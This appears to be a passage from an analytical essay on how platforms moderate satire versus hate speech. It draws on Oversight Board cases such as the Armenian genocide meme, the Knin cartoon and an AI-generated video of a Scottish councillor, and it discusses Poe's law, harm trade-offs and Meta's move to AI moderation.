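In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a popular meme in which a sweating cartoon figure can't decide which of two red buttons to press. The user had replaced the figure's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

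Two moderators looked at the comment. One thought it was hate speech, and the other thought it broke the rule against mocking victims, which Facebook cited when it removed the comment. When the user appealed, Facebook upheld the removal but changed the reason to hate speech without telling the user. Facebook objected only to the statement on the second button, which calls an ethnic group criminals. It also argued that a reader could take the sweating figure as either condemning or embracing the two statements.

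A majority of the Board disagreed and ordered Facebook to restore the comment. People usually use the two-buttons meme to point out a contradiction. The figure, which has a Turkish flag for a face, stands for a government that both denies the genocide and justifies it. Before the meme, the user had also put a "thinking face" emoji, which people often use sarcastically. On this reading, the user was quoting the claim about terrorists to attack the people who make it.

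Giving the detector the thread around the comment, as proposed in the previous section, would have helped little here. The user was replying to a picture of someone in a niqab with the caption "Not all prisoners are behind bars", on a page that discusses religion from a secular perspective. The useful context was the picture itself and some knowledge of Turkish politics. A detector that extracted only the words would have had two hateful sentences and no sign of a joke.

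The Board recommended that Facebook publish the satire exception and tell users which rule it is enforcing. It also wanted moderators to have time to assess satire and access to local teams who could explain the background. It recommended that users be able to state in an appeal that an exception applies, and that human reviewers handle those appeals first.

In the second case, an attack on an ethnic group had stayed online because, read literally, it was a fairy tale. The Oversight Board's 2022 decision *Knin cartoon* concerns an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" that a Croatian Facebook page posted in December 2021. The video is set in Knin instead of Hamelin, and a narrator explains that rats have taken over the town because they want a "pure rat country". A piper from the village of Čavoglave lures them into a tractor, they disappear forever, and everyone lives happily.

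The video never mentions Serbs. However, Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the 1990s, and Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in an operation that displaced and killed Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors, so people use tractors to taunt them. Čavoglave is the home village of the singer of a well-known anti-Serb song about the war. The rats sing a song about a Serbian leader from the Second World War. Given this background, the video celebrates the expulsion of Serbs and compares them to vermin.

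The post had more than 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times. Croatian-speaking moderators reviewed it about 40 times and cleared it each time. None of them passed it to Meta's specialist teams, and after enough clearances, an automatic system began to reject further reports. Meta changed its position only after the Board took up the case. The company first decided that the video broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not the letter, and later that it broke the letter too.

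Meta told the Board that it instructs reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, so that their decisions are consistent. The moderators apparently took this to mean that they needed an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain 40 wrong decisions, because the moderators spoke the same language and, as the Board noted, the references were clear to people who commented on the video.

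The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It also asked Meta to state that the policy covers implicit references to a group when people would reasonably understand them, and to notify users who had reported a post if Meta later reversed its decision on that post. The Board did not treat the video as satire, although the Croatian site whose name appears on it had been the subject of a parliamentary discussion about satire and free speech.

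### A satirical magazine suspended on Twitter

On New Year's Eve 2017, the police in Cologne tweeted greetings in several languages, including Arabic. Beatrix von Storch, a politician from the far-right party Alternative for Germany, asked on Twitter whether the police were trying to appease "barbaric" hordes of Muslim rapists. Twitter blocked the post. The satirical magazine *Titanic* then tweeted in her name, repeating the phrase about the hordes and complaining that her taxes were being used to placate them. In January 2018, Twitter removed this tweet too and suspended the magazine's account for about two days.

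The two messages have almost the same literal wording but different authors. Nobody who knew that *Titanic* was a satirical magazine and had seen von Storch's post could reasonably have taken the second message as sincere. Unlike the two-buttons meme, this message required no knowledge of history to understand, and the account's name appeared next to it.

A German law requiring large platforms to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint had come into full effect on 1 January. It threatened fines of up to 50 million euros for systematic failures to remove illegal posts but imposed no penalty for removing legal ones. Critics of the law cited the suspension as an early example of excessive removal, but Twitter did not explain its decision publicly and could equally have been enforcing its own rules.

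### A fake video of a Scottish councillor

Realistic AI-generated video makes this kind of mimicry harder to recognise, because it may appear without a magazine's name. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video, apparently AI-generated, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". Two people, including the councillor, reported it, but no human moderator at Meta looked at it until the Board took an interest. On 17 September 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove it.

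Meta argued that the video was satire, but only to explain why it had not labelled it as made with AI. The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), which announced the case in May, reports Meta's view that the video was unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter because it was satirical, attracted little engagement and was not posted during an election or crisis. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) more cautiously describes the video as one that "seems intended for comedic effect". Meta defended it against the charge of hate speech by arguing instead that the words were about some refugees and not refugees in general.

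The Oversight Board's published summary of its decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), does not mention satire. The fullest account of how the Board handled the satire argument is *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), a post on the small news blog Bot Mutiny. According to the post, Meta saw the video as satire that reversed the councillor's public position. A minority of the Board also called it familiar political satire, which needed an AI label but no restrictions on its reach. The majority would have wanted a stronger "High Risk" label if the video had been allowed to stay up.

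The majority found that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes. A minority thought the video was about the councillor's alleged views and that political speech should have more protection.

This disagreement is about the target of the joke, as in the example of the museum keys. The video ridicules the councillor for tolerating rape by refugees, not the idea that refugees are rapists, which viewers have to accept for the joke to work. Even if Meta was right that the video was satire of a politician, the satire exemption would not obviously have covered the claim about refugees.

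The video also differs from *Titanic*'s message, which exaggerated something von Storch had written. The councillor told the Board that the words in the video were contrary to everything she stands for. One contributor to the Oversight Board's public comments portal (*Portal de comentários públicos*) argued that the video "cannot be reduced to criticism or satire" because she never said the words. That is too broad as a general rule, since parodists have long invented quotations, but an invented quotation in a realistic video may mislead people about what a politician believes.

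### Does an intent test have to fail?

The difficulty in these cases can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Whether the satire exemption applies depends on what the author intended.
2. An author's intent is often not clear from the text.
3. Reviewers see little besides the text.

It follows that reviewers will sometimes remove satire and sometimes exempt sincere hatred.

Facebook's own definition of satire does depend on intent. But in 2022, Meta was telling its ordinary reviewers not to evaluate intent, so they could not check whether a post met that condition for the exemption. Its specialist teams could consider intent, but they saw only the posts that reviewers sent them, and nobody sent them the Knin video.

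There is good evidence that readers often cannot tell an author's intent from the text. In the experiments described earlier, they missed between a fifth and a third of the sarcasm that authors reported. Political satire may be easier to recognise than sarcasm in an ordinary tweet, because it often refers to well-known events and uses familiar formats. But the Board still disagreed about the two-buttons meme after commissioning outside research and reading 23 public comments. The minority thought that the user might have been endorsing the statements.

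It is more accurate to say that reviewers decide mainly on the literal wording than that they see little besides the text. The Knin moderators could watch the whole video, and whoever dealt with *Titanic*'s message could presumably see the name of the account, but they either did not use this information or were not allowed to. A detector that receives a single comment does have little besides the text.

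With that change, the argument is sound, but it does not show how often reviewers make these mistakes. The Board's cases can't show this either, because the Board chooses cases that affect many users or raise important policy questions. Most of the cases also involve mistakes by people, which a detector trained on the same moderators' decisions would probably repeat.

### Supplying context

Reviewers could make better decisions if users gave them the missing context. The Board asked for this in 2021, and Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes the company's commitment to let users say in an appeal that their post falls under an exception. This takes little effort, and an author can often explain a joke in a sentence.

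However, a bigot can claim to have been joking, and a sincere satirist may explain a joke badly. The person who posted the two-buttons meme told the Board that "historical events should not be censored" and that the comment was meant to point out an irony. The minority counted this explanation against the user because it did not make clear what the humour was meant to express. The author's statement is therefore most useful when it cites something a reviewer can check, such as von Storch's post.

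Checking sometimes takes a lot of work. For both the meme and the cartoon, the Board used a translation company and a research institute with more than 50 social scientists and access to 3,200 country experts. No platform could do this for every doubtful joke. An appeal also comes after the removal, when the event the author was mocking may no longer be in the news. *Titanic* got its account back within days, but by then the argument had largely shifted from the police greeting to the suspension.

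### Presuming satire, Poe's law and deniability

Another option is to leave a post up when its intent is unclear. Facebook's rule was to remove such posts. The majority in the meme case objected that satire loses much of its effect if its author has to announce it. The minority replied that satire can be ambiguous, but not about whether it is attacking the Turkish government or the Armenians. They thought users should have to make their satire explicit when it isn't obvious.

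Few authors can make their satire clear to every reader. In a 2005 online debate about creationism, a forum user called Nathan Poe remarked that, without a winking smiley or some other obvious sign of humour, someone will mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. People now apply "Poe's law" to parodies of extreme views in general. It is a joke rather than a research finding, but its serious point agrees with the experiments on intended and perceived sarcasm.

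Hate groups exploit the same ambiguity. In 2017, HuffPost published a style guide for writers at the Daily Stormer, an American neo-Nazi website. It advised them to keep the tone light, so that outsiders "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not", and stated that the humour was a ploy. That year, users of the message board 4chan spread a hoax claiming that the "OK" hand gesture was a white power symbol. Some white supremacists then adopted the gesture in earnest, and anyone photographed making it could say they were only mocking people who believed the hoax.

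Apart from the problem of deniability, people can come to hold views they first expressed as jokes, which journalists have called "irony poisoning". Their best-known example is a German man who tried to set fire to a house for refugees after exchanging racist memes and Nazi greetings online. A single case can't show that the memes caused the attack, since he may have enjoyed them because he already held those views.

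Whether moderators should presume satire when they are unsure about a post depends on how likely it is to be satire and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose they are unsure about 100 posts, of which 80 are satire and 20 are hateful, and that removing a satirical post does 1 unit of harm while leaving up a hateful one does 3. Leaving up all 100 posts does 20 × 3 = 60 units of harm and removing them all does 80, so it is better to presume satire.

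If hateful authors hear about the presumption and another 20 start to write ironically, there will be 80 satirical posts and 40 hateful ones. Leaving them all up then does 120 units of harm, while removing them all still does 80, so the presumption increases the total harm. With these weights, it reduces harm only if more than 75% of the doubtful posts are satire. In general, if *H* is the harm of leaving up a hateful post and *S* the harm of removing a satirical one, the presumption reduces harm only if the share of satire is above *H*/(*H* + *S*).

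Nobody seems to have measured this share for posts that moderators find doubtful. About 75% of the sarcastic tweets about Roma, immigrants and Muslims in the Italian test set were not hate speech, but that figure includes clear cases and ordinary complaints as well as satire. The weights are also open to argument, because removing a joke does more harm when a government already censors its subject. In the meme case, the Board noted that Turkey has prosecuted people who denounce the atrocities against Armenians, and that the journalist Hrant Dink was assassinated in 2007 after writing about them.

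A presumption could also depend on how severe the penalty is. A platform might leave a doubtful post up but not recommend it to other users, which would reduce the harm of either error. The Board rejected such measures for the Knin video because they would not have prevented the cumulative effects of hate speech, but it considered the video's meaning clear.

### Judging the likely effect

A platform could also judge a post by how its audience is likely to understand it, rather than by what the author meant. Claiming to be joking would then be no defence, and the platform could rely on evidence it can collect, such as comments and reports. The Board used the comments under the Knin video in this way, and its proposed test is whether people would reasonably understand the reference.

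The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) made a similar suggestion for AI-generated videos in a comment to the Board on a fake video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar. It argues that Meta should label a video whenever there is a reasonable risk that it will mislead a significant part of the public, whereas Meta's rule requires a "particularly high" risk.

The word "significant" matters because Poe's law implies that some readers will misunderstand almost any parody of an extreme view. If a few confused readers were enough to condemn a post, almost no such parody would be allowed. *Titanic*'s message would fail that test, since anyone who didn't know the magazine might have thought it was sincere.

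Evidence about the audience can also be hard to interpret. The video of Magyar had more than 100,000 views and over 3,000 reactions, more than 1,400 of them laughing, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026). Those who laughed may have recognised a parody, or they may have believed the video and laughed at Magyar. The 209 users who reported the post may have been misled, or they may have seen through the video and objected to it.

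In practice, the Board has combined the two tests. In the meme case, the majority relied mainly on the user's intent, but it also accepted that some Facebook users could misinterpret the meme and found that this did not increase the risk of discrimination or violence against Armenians. The effect test works well for deciding whether to label a post, since a label does little damage to a joke. It is harsher when the penalty is removal, because the author then loses the post over other people's misunderstanding.

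### Meta's move to AI moderation

Most of these remedies need people with time and local knowledge, and Meta is now cutting the number of people who review posts. In November 2026, employees told the Guardian that the company's AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints. Some teams have half to two thirds of their former staff, and one employee said that it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a "highly nuanced case". The Board had wanted moderators to consult local teams on such cases.

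Meta disputes this. It told the Guardian that, in its latest tests, its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules against violating content, and find 10% more violations. If both figures hold for ordinary posts, the systems make fewer errors of both kinds than human reviewers, which an operator could not achieve just by moving a threshold.

Neither the figures nor the complaints are specific to sarcasm. The employees may have been thinking of satire when they mentioned nuance, but they could equally have meant news reports, slang or local politics. They have reasons to criticise a system that is replacing their colleagues, but they are also the people best placed to notice its errors.

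Meta's figures are averages over all posts in its tests, so they could hide worse results on sarcasm. Suppose human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them on sarcastic posts, and an AI system made 870 on the same material, 150 of them on sarcastic posts. The system would have made 13% fewer mistakes overall but three times as many on sarcasm. It is equally possible that most of the improvement came from sarcastic posts.

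The figures also depend on how Meta decides what counts as a mistake. About 40 human decisions on the Knin video were wrong in the same way. If the correct answers in Meta's tests came from reviewers following the same instructions, the tests would have marked an AI system wrong for recognising that the rats represented Serbs.
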